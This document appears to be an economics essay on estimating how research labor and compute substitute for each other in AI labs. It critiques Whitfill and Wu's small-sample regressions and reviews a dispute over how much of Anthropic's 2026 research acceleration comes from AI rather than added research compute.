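Until 2024, headcount was at least a rough measure of research labor. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its median researcher now uses $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. Over 250 working days, that is $600,000 a year, comparable to a second salary, although running its own models presumably costs OpenAI less than list price.

AI usage has also grown too fast for yearly data to track. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, reports that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many output tokens (the chunks of text a model writes) in June 2026 as in November 2025. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* finds a similarly steep rise in the value of that usage. Neither series measures labor, because an agent that fails three times before it succeeds does no more research than one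 that succeeds at once, but it writes more tokens.

Suppose AI lets each researcher do the work of two and raises the lab's spending per researcher by 50%. A unit of research labor then costs 25% less, but the recorded wage hasn't changed. With a true σ of 0.5, the lab would raise its compute per human researcher by 73% at the same measured prices. This is a compute-biased change like those discussed earlier. It pushes the estimate toward substitution if wages are rising relative to chip prices, and toward complementarity if chip rents are rising faster than wages, as they did in early 2026.

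The analyst must also decide how to classify the compute that runs the agents. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* treats this inference compute as a separate input from experimental compute, but a lab's accounts may combine the two. If a lab spends $3 million per researcher on experiments and $600,000 on agents, counting both as research compute overstates the experimental part by 20%, and the overstatement grows as agents do more of the work. The same paper calls for labs to publish how their research spending divides among people, data, experiments and inference, which would let analysts separate the two kinds of compute.

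Even with that breakdown, chip prices would be less useful for estimating σ than they used to be. In Whitfill and Wu's model, an automated researcher needs a certain amount of compute to run, and better algorithms reduce that amount. If chip rents double, experiments and automated researchers both become twice as expensive, so their relative price doesn't change. The large fall in chip prices, which supplied most of the variation between 2014 and 2024, would then drop out of the regression. Only changes in how efficiently automated researchers run would still move the relative price, and those changes come from the same research whose inputs the regression is meant to explain.

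## What four labs and 27 observations can show

Even without the biases covered so far, estimates from four labs would be imprecise. Imprecision determines which values of σ the data can rule out, but it doesn't bias the estimate toward complementarity or substitution. The most important value is 1, where the ceiling on research effort disappears.

### Two labs carry the result

This table sets out the years that Whitfill and Wu list for each lab, along with the lab's approximate weight in the raw-compute estimate:

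| Lab | Years listed | Lab-years | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 2014–2024 | 11 | 64% |
| OpenAI | 2016–2024 | 9 | 35% |
| Anthropic | 2022–2024 | 3 | 1% |
| DeepSeek | 2023–2024 | 2 | 0.3% |

The listed lab-years account for only 25 of the 27 observations, but the robustness checks help identify the other two. Dropping 2024 removes four observations, one for each lab, so neither extra is from that year. The sample from 2020 onward has 16 observations where the list implies 15, so one extra falls between 2020 and 2023 and the other before 2020. Neither is DeepMind's, because its 11 observations match the list. Anthropic and DeepSeek did not exist before 2020, so the earlier one must be OpenAI's, probably for 2015, the year it was founded. The later one is probably Anthropic's for 2021, also its founding year.

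Because each lab has its own constant, the raw-compute estimate is a weighted average of the slopes that each lab's data would give alone. A lab's weight is the sum of squared deviations of its log relative price from its average. If that price grows at the same steady rate at every lab, a lab with n years of data gets a weight proportional to n(n² − 1), which is 1,320 for DeepMind and 6 for DeepSeek. Including the two probable founding years changes the split to 56% for DeepMind and 42% for OpenAI, but the other two labs still get almost no weight.

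The estimate of σ is 2.30 for DeepMind alone and 2.58 overall, so the slope for the other labs, almost entirely OpenAI, must be about 3. The overall estimate is in effect an average of these two slopes.

### Why the clustered errors are too small

Clustered standard errors assume that errors are unrelated across labs. For the raw-compute model, the formula measures how far each lab's own slope lies from the common slope, weights those distances, squares them and adds them up.

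The regression fits the common slope to these same labs, so these distances are smaller than the distances from the true σ. Suppose two labs have equal weight and their slopes scatter independently around the true σ with variance v. The average of the two slopes has variance v/2, but the formula gives only v/4 on average. The usual correction multiplies this estimate by G/(G − 1), where G is the number of clusters. With two clusters the factor is 2, which raises the average estimate to v/2. If two tiny labs bring the number of clusters to four, the factor is only 4/3 and the standard error is about 18% too small, though a further adjustment for sample size offsets part of this.

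The result is also erratic because, with two labs, the standard error depends only on the gap between their slopes. If the slopes happen to agree, the estimate looks precise.

Shared shocks make this much worse, because they move both labs' slopes together and leave the gap between them small. If the two labs' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the true variance of the average rises to 0.75v, while the formula with its 4/3 correction gives about 0.17v, so the standard error is less than half what it should be. Because the labs' histories track each other so closely, shared shocks are probably a bigger problem than the small number of labs.

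With only one lab, the formula can't give a usable standard error, because the lab's slope and the common slope are the same. The standard error of 0.56 published for DeepMind alone therefore can't be clustered by lab.

### Intervals with the right multiplier

A 95% confidence interval usually extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. When the standard error is uncertain, the interval should be wider. The usual rule takes the multiplier from a t distribution whose degrees of freedom equal the number of clusters minus one. With four labs as the clusters, there are three degrees of freedom and the multiplier is 3.18.

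Whitfill and Wu publish standard errors but no intervals. Their figures imply these:

| Model and standard error | Interval with 1.96 | Interval with 3.18 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw compute, clustered (0.34) | 1.91 to 3.25 | 1.50 to 3.67 |
| Raw compute, simulation (0.66) | 1.30 to 3.87 | 0.49 to 4.67 |
| Frontier experiments, clustered (0.18) | −0.45 to 0.24 | −0.66 to 0.46 |
| Frontier experiments, simulation (0.42) | −0.92 to 0.72 | −1.44 to 1.23 |

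With a multiplier of 1.96, every interval excludes 1, so the two models seem to contradict each other firmly. With a multiplier of 3.18 and the larger standard errors, both models' intervals include 1. The raw-compute interval starts at a σ of 0.49. At that value and with equal weights, there is a cap on how far adding researchers can raise research effort, at about twice today's level. Without the impossible negative values, the frontier-experiments interval runs from 0, where extra researchers add nothing, to 1.23, where there is no cap.

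Those two wide intervals overlap between 0.49 and 1.23. The overlap doesn't show that the true σ is probably in that range, because each interval is valid only if its own model is correct.

Even 3.18 is probably too small. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022) explain in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, a guide for applied economists, that the proof behind the t rule requires clusters of equal size and errors that are only weakly related within each cluster. The labs' data violate the first condition and probably the second. They warn that the rule is often far too lenient when clusters are few. They add that tiny clusters barely count, so a sample with 5 large clusters and 15 tiny ones behaves like one with only 5 clusters.

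By that reasoning, the AI data are effectively a sample of two labs. The multiplier for two clusters is 12.7, which would widen the raw-compute interval to between −1.75 and 6.92 even with the smaller standard error. That interval is only a rough illustration of how little we can learn from two labs.

MacKinnon and colleagues report that the jackknife standard error tends to be more reliable. It is calculated by dropping one cluster at a time and measuring how much the estimate changes. With the approximate weights above, the jackknife standard error for raw compute is 0.4 to 0.5 instead of 0.34, and the lower end of the interval falls to between 1.0 and 1.3. An exact calculation would need only the data Whitfill and Wu have posted.

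### What the simulation adds

The intervals that include 1 use the standard errors from Whitfill and Wu's Monte Carlo simulation, which adds random noise to the data. These are an improvement on ordinary clustered standard errors, which treat guessed wages as known.

According to an earlier online version of the paper, the simulation also includes a clustered bootstrap, which normally means redrawing whole labs at random with replacement. When four labs are redrawn this way, there is a 32% chance that the sample leaves out DeepMind and about a 6% chance that it leaves out both DeepMind and OpenAI. If both are missing, the estimate of σ depends on a handful of observations from two young companies.

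Some of the resulting errors look odd. In the sample from 2020 onward, the simulation error is slightly smaller than the clustered one, although extra noise should make an estimate less certain. In the sample without 2024, the two are identical to three decimal places, which might be a copying mistake. The earlier version of the paper also gave a simulation error of 0.30 for frontier experiments, rather than 0.42, with the same estimate and clustered error. With an error of 0.30, the interval would end at 0.85 and exclude 1. Whitfill and Wu do not explain the revision, so whether the interval includes 1 is less certain than the table suggests.

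The simulation leaves out division bias and may also understate lasting errors. If the noise is independent from year to year, it mostly cancels out over 25 lab-years. For example, if measured compute is typically wrong by a factor of two and the relative price grows by 0.35 a year in logs, independent errors would give σ a standard error of only about 0.15.

Now suppose that measured compute at every lab drifts steadily from a third of its true level in 2014 to three times its true level in 2024. The typical error is still a factor of two, but the estimate of σ rises by about 0.6, and the opposite drift would lower it by the same amount. An analyst who doesn't know the direction of the drift should treat this as additional uncertainty, most of which is left out if the errors are simulated as independent draws.

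Neither kind of standard error includes the uncertainty about which model to use. The two models' estimates of σ differ by 2.7, about four times the larger simulation error.

### The bootstrap runs out of patterns

Economists often use the wild cluster bootstrap when they have few clusters. *Bootstrap-Based Improvements for Inference with Clustered Errors* (Cameron, Gelbach and Miller, 2008) proposed it because standard tests reject true hypotheses too often with five to thirty clusters, and four labs fall below that range.

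To test whether σ is 1, an analyst would first fix σ at 1 in the regression and save each lab's residuals, the differences between the observed and fitted values. The analyst then tosses a coin for each lab, keeping the signs of all its residuals on heads and reversing them all on tails. Adding these residuals back to the fitted values produces an artificial dataset in which σ is 1. The analyst re-estimates σ on this dataset, divides its distance from 1 by its standard error, and repeats the process many times with new coin tosses. The p-value is the share of artificial datasets whose ratio is at least as large, ignoring sign, as the ratio in the real data.

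Reversing all of a lab's residuals together preserves the relationship between its years. But with four labs, there are only 16 combinations of reversed and unreversed residuals. Reversing none reproduces the real data, and reversing all four produces its mirror image, with an equally large ratio. At least 2 of the 16 combinations therefore match the real result, so the p-value can't fall below 0.125. However badly σ = 1 fitted the data, this test could not reject it at the usual 5% level, or even at 10%.

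Some programs count only ratios strictly larger than the real one, so they may report a p-value of zero, which would reflect the shortage of patterns rather than strong evidence. Choosing among six multipliers instead of two raises the number of patterns to 1,296 and removes the floor on the p-value, but adds no information about the labs. Reversing the signs for Anthropic or DeepSeek barely changes the estimate anyway.

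With coin tosses, the smallest possible p-value would fall to 0.063 with five labs and 0.031 with six, so a test needs at least six labs to reject at the 5% level.

### More labs or more years

Two more years of data from every lab on the same trend would reduce the standard error by about 25% if yearly errors were independent. But the multiplier would still be 3.18, the bootstrap's floor would still be 0.125, and a steady drift in the data would distort σ as much as before. Data from years that break the trend are more useful. For instance, chip rents rose in early 2026, though by then list prices understated scarcity and AI was doing part of the research.

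Doubling the number of labs would help more, provided the new labs carried similar weight and had independent errors. The standard error would fall by 29% and the multiplier would drop from 3.18 to 2.36. Together, these changes would cut the width of the interval nearly in half. If the estimate stayed at 2.58, the wider raw-compute interval would shrink to 1.48 to 3.68 and exclude 1.

Going from four labs to eight would help much less if all eight experienced the same shocks. If the errors of any two labs had a correlation of 0.5, the extra labs would reduce the true standard error by only 5%. The most useful labs to add would be those whose wages or compute costs moved differently from DeepMind's and OpenAI's.

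MiniMax and Z.ai, the two Chinese companies with published compute spending, are obvious candidates to add to the sample. Denain and Wu put research and development compute spending at $141 million for MiniMax and $216 million for Z.ai, each over a recent twelve-month period. Epoch AI also separates staffing costs for both companies, which it could not do for Anthropic. Adding them would bring the number of labs to six, and reported spending would replace the one-third rule for these two companies.

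MiniMax's figures are cleaner than Z.ai's. According to the newsletter ChinaTalk, MiniMax's prospectus shows that it has no training clusters of its own, so it pays rental prices. Z.ai owns some equipment, and its disclosed figure covers only fees to outside providers. But Denain and Wu had to assume a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour for both companies, so their data contain no measured difference in compute prices. Training costs are also uncertain. A single MiniMax video model might have cost from $5 million to $51 million, which would add a lot of noise to a count of frontier experiments.

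A bigger obstacle is that a lab with only one year of data adds nothing to the estimate of σ when each lab has its own constant. An analyst could drop the constants and compare labs directly, but permanent differences between labs, such as a preference for large experiments, would then bias the estimate. Keeping the constants requires several years of staffing and compute figures from each lab.

For US companies, Epoch AI released a dataset in 2026 on who uses the world's AI chips. It covers total compute, not research compute specifically. The company that owns the chips also may not be the one using them. SpaceX, for example, rents capacity to Anthropic and Google. Denain and Wu expect share listings by OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic to be the next good source. Filings by OpenAI and Anthropic would improve the data on labs already in the sample, and filings by SpaceX would add a new lab.

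*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, whose nine authors include Whitfill and Wu, calls the pair's 2025 findings inconclusive. It asks labs for a breakdown of research spending and for staff numbers split by seniority and between researchers and engineers. If a new lab published five years of such figures and its relative price followed the common trend, it would have only about a tenth of DeepMind's weight. A price path three times as steep would raise its weight ninefold, making it nearly equal to DeepMind's.

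## Estimates from research output, and the noise in it

Better spending data will arrive slowly, so an analyst might prefer to estimate σ from research output, using a regression. This is difficult because σ has little effect on output unless the mix of labor and compute changes a lot, and measures of AI progress disagree widely.

Most work of this kind uses an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for whole economies. With A for the efficiency of algorithms and F for research effort,

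ln(growth rate of A) = constant + λ ln F − β ln A.

The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work, and β is above 0 if ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve. Nobody observes F, so the analyst replaces it with the CES formula. Near a reference mix of inputs, a simpler expression comes close to that formula. In units where compute and labor both equal 1 at the reference mix,

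ln F ≈ γ ln K + (1 − γ) ln L + ½ργ(1 − γ)[ln(K/L)]².

The first two terms are the Cobb–Douglas function, whatever the value of σ. Only the squared term contains ρ, which equals (σ − 1)/σ. This term is negative for complements, because a lopsided mix produces less effort than Cobb–Douglas predicts, and positive for substitutes. Estimating σ from output therefore requires measuring the curvature that the squared term adds.

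The elasticity of substitution, σ, has little effect on research effort when the mix of labor and compute changes only slightly. With equal weights on the two inputs, doubling compute while keeping the same staff raises effort by 33% if σ is 0.5 and by 46% if σ is 2, so effort is about 9% higher in the second case. Quadrupling compute widens the difference to 41%.

Measures of output are not precise enough to detect a 9% difference in effort. If progress is proportional to effort, 9% more effort turns a threefold annual gain into a 3.3-fold one. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* collects estimates of algorithmic progress that range from 1.5 times a year, for small models in the first stage of training, to 10 times a year for the whole process. The two estimates for the whole process, 3.5 and 10 times a year, imply growth rates that differ by a factor of 1.8.

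### Errors in output and in inputs

Random noise in output makes the estimate of σ less precise but doesn't bias it. Suppose measured growth rates are typically off by about 40%, which is modest compared with the spread of published estimates, and compute per researcher typically differs from the reference mix by a factor of two. With equal weights and λ = 1, the standard error of ρ is then about 4.1 divided by the square root of the number of observations. Distinguishing a σ of 0.7 from a σ of 1 would take about 370 independent lab-years.

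If compute per researcher typically varied by a factor of four, 23 lab-years would be enough. Halving the noise in output would only reduce the number of lab-years needed from 370 to about 93. An analyst should therefore look for labs with very different mixes of inputs before trying to refine the measure of progress.

Some errors in measured output are correlated with the inputs, and these can bias the estimate of σ. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates algorithmic progress at a factor of 1.5 a year for small models and 2.5 a year for frontier models. Labs with more compute measure their algorithms on larger models, so their algorithms appear to improve faster. If this advantage grows steadily with the logarithm of compute, it mostly inflates the estimated weight on compute. If it appears only at the largest scale, it bends the curve of output against log compute upward,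 which pushes the estimate of σ toward substitution.

Noise in the measured inputs biases estimates of σ toward 1. Suppose random error accounts for 20% of the variance in measured compute per researcher. If the data are normally distributed, the estimated linear effect of that ratio shrinks to 80% of its true size, and the squared term shrinks to 64%. If the weights are known, a true σ of 0.5 would then be estimated as 0.61, and a true σ of 2 as 1.47.

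### Inputs that grow together

Data from a lab whose staff and compute grow almost in proportion provide very little information about σ. If compute per researcher typically differs from the reference mix by only 20%, the estimate in the example requires more than 50,000 lab-years of data instead of 370.

OpenAI's mix of compute and labor changed steadily. Ho and Whitfill put annual growth from 2022 to 2025 at 1.3 in logs for the company's compute and 0.85 for its staff, so compute per employee almost quadrupled in three years. If effort is measured relative to the middle of that period, the levels implied by a σ of 0.5 and a σ of 2 differ by about 9% at either end.

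A bend that small could have other causes. If the difficulty of finding new ideas rose faster than the equation allows, progress would slow late in the period, which would push the estimate toward complementarity. A late acceleration would push it toward substitution. Ho and Whitfill suspect that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, may have caused such an acceleration.

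They had only an average growth rate for software quality, so they could not test whether growth sped up or slowed down. They assumed it was steady, which leaves no variation for σ to explain.

### Evidence from computer vision papers

Research papers offer more variety than labs do. For *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022) collected 151 image-recognition models published between 2012 and 2021. Their regressions use 96 models that classify images and 40 that locate objects in them. They measure output as each model's gain in accuracy over the models other researchers used as a baseline at the time, and compute as the number of operations in the final training run.

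For labor, they scored the human capital of each paper's authors. They trained a neural network on 49,251 machine-learning papers to reduce the authors' records to a single score and use it to predict citations and the standing of the journal or conference. The score predicted more than 55% of the variation in such outcomes for papers outside the training data, four to five times as much as common measures such as past citations.

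The main regressions compare papers from the same year, which removes trends that all the papers share. With both tasks combined, 1% more compute was associated with 0.145% faster progress, and 1% more human capital with 0.278% faster progress. Besiroglu and colleagues then added the squared term and re-estimated σ on 10,000 random resamples of the data. The estimates clustered tightly around 1 and were slightly above 1 for the tasks with the most data.

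Several errors affect this result, and they don't all bias it in the same direction. The compute figures leave out trial runs and the human capital score is only a proxy, and this noise in the inputs pulls the estimate of σ toward 1. The approximation also pulls it toward 1, because it holds only near the reference mix, and compute in these papers varies by more than four orders of magnitude. If the ratio of compute to human capital runs from a hundredth to a hundred times its middle value, a parabola through the middle and the two ends gives an estimate of 0.62 when the true σ is 0.5, and 1.72 when it is 2.

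The calculation of σ has the opposite effect. It divides the coefficient on the squared term by half the product of the two input coefficients, which is correct if those coefficients add up to 1. In the combined data they add up to 0.42, so the calculation makes ρ about 2.4 times too large and moves σ away from 1.

These errors roughly cancel in a plausible case. With noise at 20% of the variance and the same wide range of mixes, a true σ of 0.5 would be estimated at about 0.52, well below the published estimates, which cluster around 1. The study is therefore evidence against strong complementarity in these papers, unless its inputs are much noisier than this.

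The study's σ is weaker evidence about AI labs because it describes how easily skilled authors can replace training compute in producing a better model, while the bottleneck debate concerns how easily researchers can replace experiment compute in producing a better algorithm. These differ because a bigger training run makes a model more accurate even if the algorithm stays the same.

### Inputs that barely predict progress

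An analyst should check that the measured inputs predict progress at all before asking how two inputs combine. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) ran this check in *Estimating Idea Production* by comparing Jones's equation with a version in which λ is 0, so that research inputs have no effect. They report that the equation with measured inputs often did no better than this version.

One failure involves the US data on productivity and the number of researchers from 1948 to 2014, which underlie a well-known finding that ideas are getting harder to find. A model without research inputs fits these data almost as well as one with them, and the test does not reject it (p = 0.13). The two series have a correlation of 0.974. Erdil and colleagues calculate that this correlation makes the 67 years of data about as informative as 3 years for estimating λ and β separately.

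The chess program Stockfish passed the test, with a p-value of 0.004. Erdil and colleagues had 255 measurements of its efficiency and used the number of tests per day on the project's shared testing platform as the input. They estimated the returns to research, λ/β, at 0.825, meaning that a 1% increase in effort eventually raises efficiency by 0.825%. Simply dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of testing gives 2.4, almost three times as high.

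Even this unusually good dataset can't provide an estimate of σ. Running tests uses computing power, so the number of tests measures research compute more closely than labor, and the equation has no separate term for the programmers. The number of tests may also be endogenous, since people may run more of them when the work looks promising. Erdil and colleagues looked for an instrument but found none they trusted, and concluded that the error could go in either direction, depending on how people respond to promising results.

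For each of computer vision, reinforcement learning and two older kinds of software, they had only one average rate of progress, which they combined with counts of published authors and broad prior assumptions about the parameters. For computer vision, this gave returns to research of 1.4, with a 90% interval from 0.8 to 2.4. An average rate can narrow the range for these returns, but it provides no information about how labor and compute combine.

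### Studies that assume the weights

Growth accounting avoids the regression. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* shows that, in a period of steady progress, the returns to research equal the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. The growth rate of effort is the average of the inputs' growth rates, weighted by their shares of spending.

Ho and Whitfill applied this approach to OpenAI. By their figures, algorithmic efficiency grew by 1.1 a year in logs, or about threefold. They put compute's share of research spending at 0.67, so effort grew by 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85, or 1.15 a year in logs. The returns are therefore 1.1 / 1.15, or 0.96.

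Their spending share of 0.67 is the midpoint between 0.59 and 0.75. The lower figure uses only reported salaries and research compute. The higher one counts only research staff, but includes their equity and a broader set of research costs. Using a spending share as a weight assumes that labs minimize costs. The estimated returns hardly depend on the share, because both inputs grew quickly. A share of 0.59 gives returns of 0.99, and a share of 0.75 gives 0.93. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* assumes that both inputs grew threefold a year, and in that case the share makes no difference.

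Labor's share matters much more once AI systems do the research and compute stays fixed. Under Cobb–Douglas, better software then feeds back into research only through labor, which has a third of the weight, so Ho and Whitfill divide their estimates of returns by three. The resulting estimates are all below 1, the threshold for a software intelligence explosion. Even progress of 10 times a year would give an estimate of only about 0.67.

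Dividing by three is correct only if σ is 1, as assumed here. If labor grows tenfold while compute stays fixed, labor's weight falls from a third to 5% at a σ of 0.5 and rises to 61% at a σ of 2. The growth accounting can't show which of these would happen.

Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, also set σ to 1. They fitted a Cobb–Douglas function to six measures of AI output spanning up to five decades: papers, patents, chess ratings, two benchmarks and an index covering 8,858 task–dataset combinations. Their inputs are the computing power of the US stock of computers and the number of computer scientists and systems analysts.

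They set compute's weight at 0.20, because payroll accounts for about 80% of the value added by US research firms. They estimated only a constant for each series. The model explains 66% to 93% of the variation, depending on the series, and they call its simplicity remarkable. But a good fit to series that mostly grow smoothly is weak evidence that σ is 1, because it doesn't rule out other values.

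Douglas and Verstyuk's data also show how a missing input could distort an estimate of σ. AI benchmarks improved faster in recent years than their model predicts, and they suggest that this is because AI research took a larger share of all computing. Revenue at the chipmaker Nvidia, as a share of US investment in computers, rose from 3% in 2010 to 18% in 2022. If AI's share of computing also rose sixfold, that alone would raise output by 43%, given a weight of 0.20 on compute. A regression that omitted this increase would show progress accelerating as compute per worker grew, which would push the estimate of σ toward substitution.

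These studies also disagree about the weights:

| Study | Compute's weight | Effort with 1,000 times the labor, if σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Douglas and Verstyuk | 0.20 | about 250 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, both tasks | 0.34 | about 94 |
| Ho and Whitfill | 0.67 | about 10 |

The weights variously describe a whole research industry, individual papers and one company. Still, the choice of which weight to borrow from this literature can change a forecast 25-fold, even with σ fixed at 1.

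### Ideas from outside the lab

OpenAI's algorithms improve partly because of research done elsewhere, which measures of its own staff and compute don't count. Ho and Whitfill think these spillovers make their estimate of returns too low, because labor and compute in academia probably grew more slowly than at the labs. If outside research provided half the effective effort behind OpenAI's progress and grew by 0.5 a year in logs, total effort would have grown by 0.83 a year instead of 1.15, and the estimated returns would rise from 0.96 to 1.33.

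The correction would be smaller if outside ideas often fail on frontier models, a possibility Ho and Whitfill also raise. The bias is reversed for a lab that grows slowly while copying faster-growing rivals, because dividing its progress by the growth of its own inputs overstates the returns.

The effect of spillovers on the estimate of σ depends on which labs benefit. If every lab gains equally from published work in a given year, including a constant for that year removes the spillover. If the labs with the least compute per researcher copy the most, they make more progress than their inputs can explain, which raises one end of the curve and pushes the estimate toward substitution. The same happens if the labs with the most compute per researcher gain the most, perhaps because only they can test borrowed ideas at full scale.

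Secrecy can also bias the estimated weights on human capital and compute. Besiroglu and colleagues assume that all teams share the same stock of knowledge in a given year. They acknowledge that if the strongest teams keep trade secrets, the regression attributes the benefit of those secrets to human capital and understates the importance of compute.

### Could control functions help?

Endogeneity affects the output regression too. If a lab expands staff and compute in proportion because it has a promising method, the regression overstates λ, the effect of effort on progress, but does not bias the coefficient on the squared term. The analyst divides that coefficient by λ to recover ρ, so overstating λ shrinks ρ toward 0 and moves σ toward 1. If the estimate of λ is twice the true value, a true σ of 0.5 appears as 0.67 and a true σ of 2 as 1.33.

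Control-function methods are designed to remove this kind of bias by using a firm's behavior to infer its hidden productivity. Olley and Pakes (1996) use investment. If two firms have the same capital and one invests more, the analyst infers that it is more productive. The analyst then adds a flexible function of capital and investment to the output regression to stand in for productivity. Ackerberg, Caves and Frazer (2015) instead use purchases of materials, given the firm's capital and labor, and estimate the effects of those two inputs in a second stage.

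These methods need many firms because the data must determine the shape of the flexible function. A cubic function of two variables has 10 coefficients, and one of three variables has 20. Whitfill and Wu have 27 observations, only 7 more than the number of coefficients in the three-variable cubic, and that is before estimating anything about research. Those observations also come from just four labs with similar histories. The second stage also requires repeated observations of each firm, so Besiroglu and colleagues' papers would help only if the same teams appeared several times.

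Even with data from more labs, the methods would still assume that a more productive firm always buys more of the chosen input, as Norris Keiller and colleagues explain. That assumption can fail when firms pay different prices, face adjustment costs or make mistakes. For example, a lab with an excellent idea would look unproductive if it could not get more GPUs during a chip shortage.

The standard versions also assume only one kind of hidden productivity, which raises the output of all inputs equally. They therefore rule out compute-biased change, such as a sudden increase in belief in large experiments. Norris Keiller and colleagues cite two methods that allow productivity to favor one input, but warn that separating two kinds of technical change is harder.

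Their own method uses firms' forecasts of their output and inputs, instead of their purchases, to infer productivity. It works with a single year of data and doesn't require firms to choose inputs optimally. They tested it on British electronics makers, shops and restaurants, using a national survey of businesses. It still assumes one kind of productivity and relies on comparing many firms, and there are too few frontier labs for that.

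## The dispute over Anthropic's acceleration in 2026

Outsiders who estimate σ from research output have to guess at a lab's labor and compute. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had access to one lab's own records for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, 2026. METR did not estimate σ, but it divided the credit for Anthropic's faster progress between AI and everything else, and that division is subject to the problem of joint choice. If AI makes researchers more productive, the lab has a reason to give them more compute, and progress then speeds up because of both the higher productivity and the added compute.

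### What METR found

From August to October, METR's assessors spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, with a combined workload of roughly 2.5 full-time jobs, according to Bot Mutiny's news summary *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI usage.

The measure of progress was AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the index has grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the scores give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests that this last figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores are too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Overall, METR judges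 that progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled in speed, though it would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

METR also guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) writes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Readers can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic, which could redact anything that wasn't public, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress. Cotra (2026) adds in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the redactions cover METR's reasons for crediting AI. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

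METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Research compute could still have caused it, since it can grow while final training runs stay on trend. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the dispute, METR's only statement about experiment compute was that it saw no significant bottleneck over the next twelve months. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind METR's view of bottlenecks. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety before METR reached any conclusion on it.

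### Tadepalli's arithmetic

On November 28, Tadepalli (2026) argued in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that METR had overstated AI's contribution. If AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong incentive to expand research compute in proportion. Accounting for that expansion brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%.

The calculation assumes that software progress is proportional to

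L^0.55 × K^0.45,

where L now counts AI labor as well as human labor. It helps to measure both inputs relative to where their old trends would have put them. Ordinary growth in compute already supported the old pace of progress, so only growth above the trend can explain an acceleration.

Suppose AI multiplies labor by u. One more unit of compute adds progress in proportion to (L/K)^0.55, so compute becomes more valuable as soon as labor rises. If the price of compute and the value of progress stay the same, the lab keeps adding compute until L/K is back where it started. That happens when compute has also grown by a factor of u. Progress then rises by

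u^0.55 × u^0.45 = u.

In logs, labor accounts for 55% of this gain and compute for 45%. Tadepalli applies this split to the 80% that METR attributes to AI, so AI accounts for 44% (0.55 × 80) and research compute for 36%. METR had already attributed the other 20% to other causes, and Tadepalli leaves that share unchanged.

The exponents come from Ryan Greenblatt, who proposed them in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an essay on an earlier Anthropic model. They are his judgment and he did not estimate them from data. He finds 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible, in either order, and trusts the formula only for increases of less than about thirtyfold. The choice matters a good deal here:

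| Labor's exponent | AI's share | Research compute's share | Other causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 24% | 56% | 20% |
| 0.55 | 44% | 36% | 20% |
| 0.7 | 56% | 24% | 20% |

Spending data could narrow this range, since a cost-minimizing lab's spending shares should match the exponents. According to Barlark, Tadepalli cites estimates that labs spend less on staff than on research compute, which would put labor's exponent below 0.55 and AI's share below 44%. But this check relies on data from other companies, because Epoch AI has no separate staffing figure for Anthropic. Payroll also excludes the cost of running AI researchers, which this formula counts as labor.

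The inferred gain in Anthropic's researchers' productivity also depends on how much research compute grew. Cotra reasons that for overall progress to double its pace, software progress must be two to three times as fast as before, because growth in training compute has not sped up. With equal exponents on labor and compute and no extra research compute, labor must speed up by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. If research compute grew in step with labor, a speedup of 2 to 3 times would be enough.

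### Expensive compute and slow reallocation

Tadepalli infers the growth in research compute from Anthropic's incentives, so the argument depends on Anthropic being able to get more compute at a roughly constant cost. It probably can't, because it has to buy chips in a tight market or take them from training runs and paying customers.

Let the marginal cost of research compute rise in proportion to K^η. The lab now stops adding compute when (L/K)^0.55 has risen as much as K^η, which gives

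ln K = [0.55/(0.55 + η)] × ln u.

The fraction in brackets is how much of the full proportional expansion the lab makes. With METR's 20% for other causes left alone, the results are:

| Marginal cost when research compute doubles | Part of the full expansion made | AI's share |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 100% | 44% |
| Rises 15% | 73% | 50% |
| Rises 50% | 48% | 57% |
| Rises 2.4-fold | 31% | 64% |
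| Rises fourfold | 22% | 68% |

The claim that AI's share is below half is therefore fragile, because it fails if each doubling of research compute raises the marginal cost of compute by only 15%. The jump in chip rents in early 2026 makes a constant marginal cost hard to believe, though it doesn't show how steeply Anthropic's own costs rise. An AI share somewhat above half is easier to defend than 44%.

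Barlark reports that Tadepalli considered rising costs and concluded that AI's share reaches 80% only if marginal cost rises about 2.5-fold with every doubling. The formula above gives nearly the same threshold, 2.4-fold, but for AI's share of the combined gain from labor and compute. At that threshold, AI accounts for 80% of the whole acceleration only if METR's other causes contributed nothing. If those causes account for 20%, AI's share of the whole can be 80% only if research compute did not respond at all.

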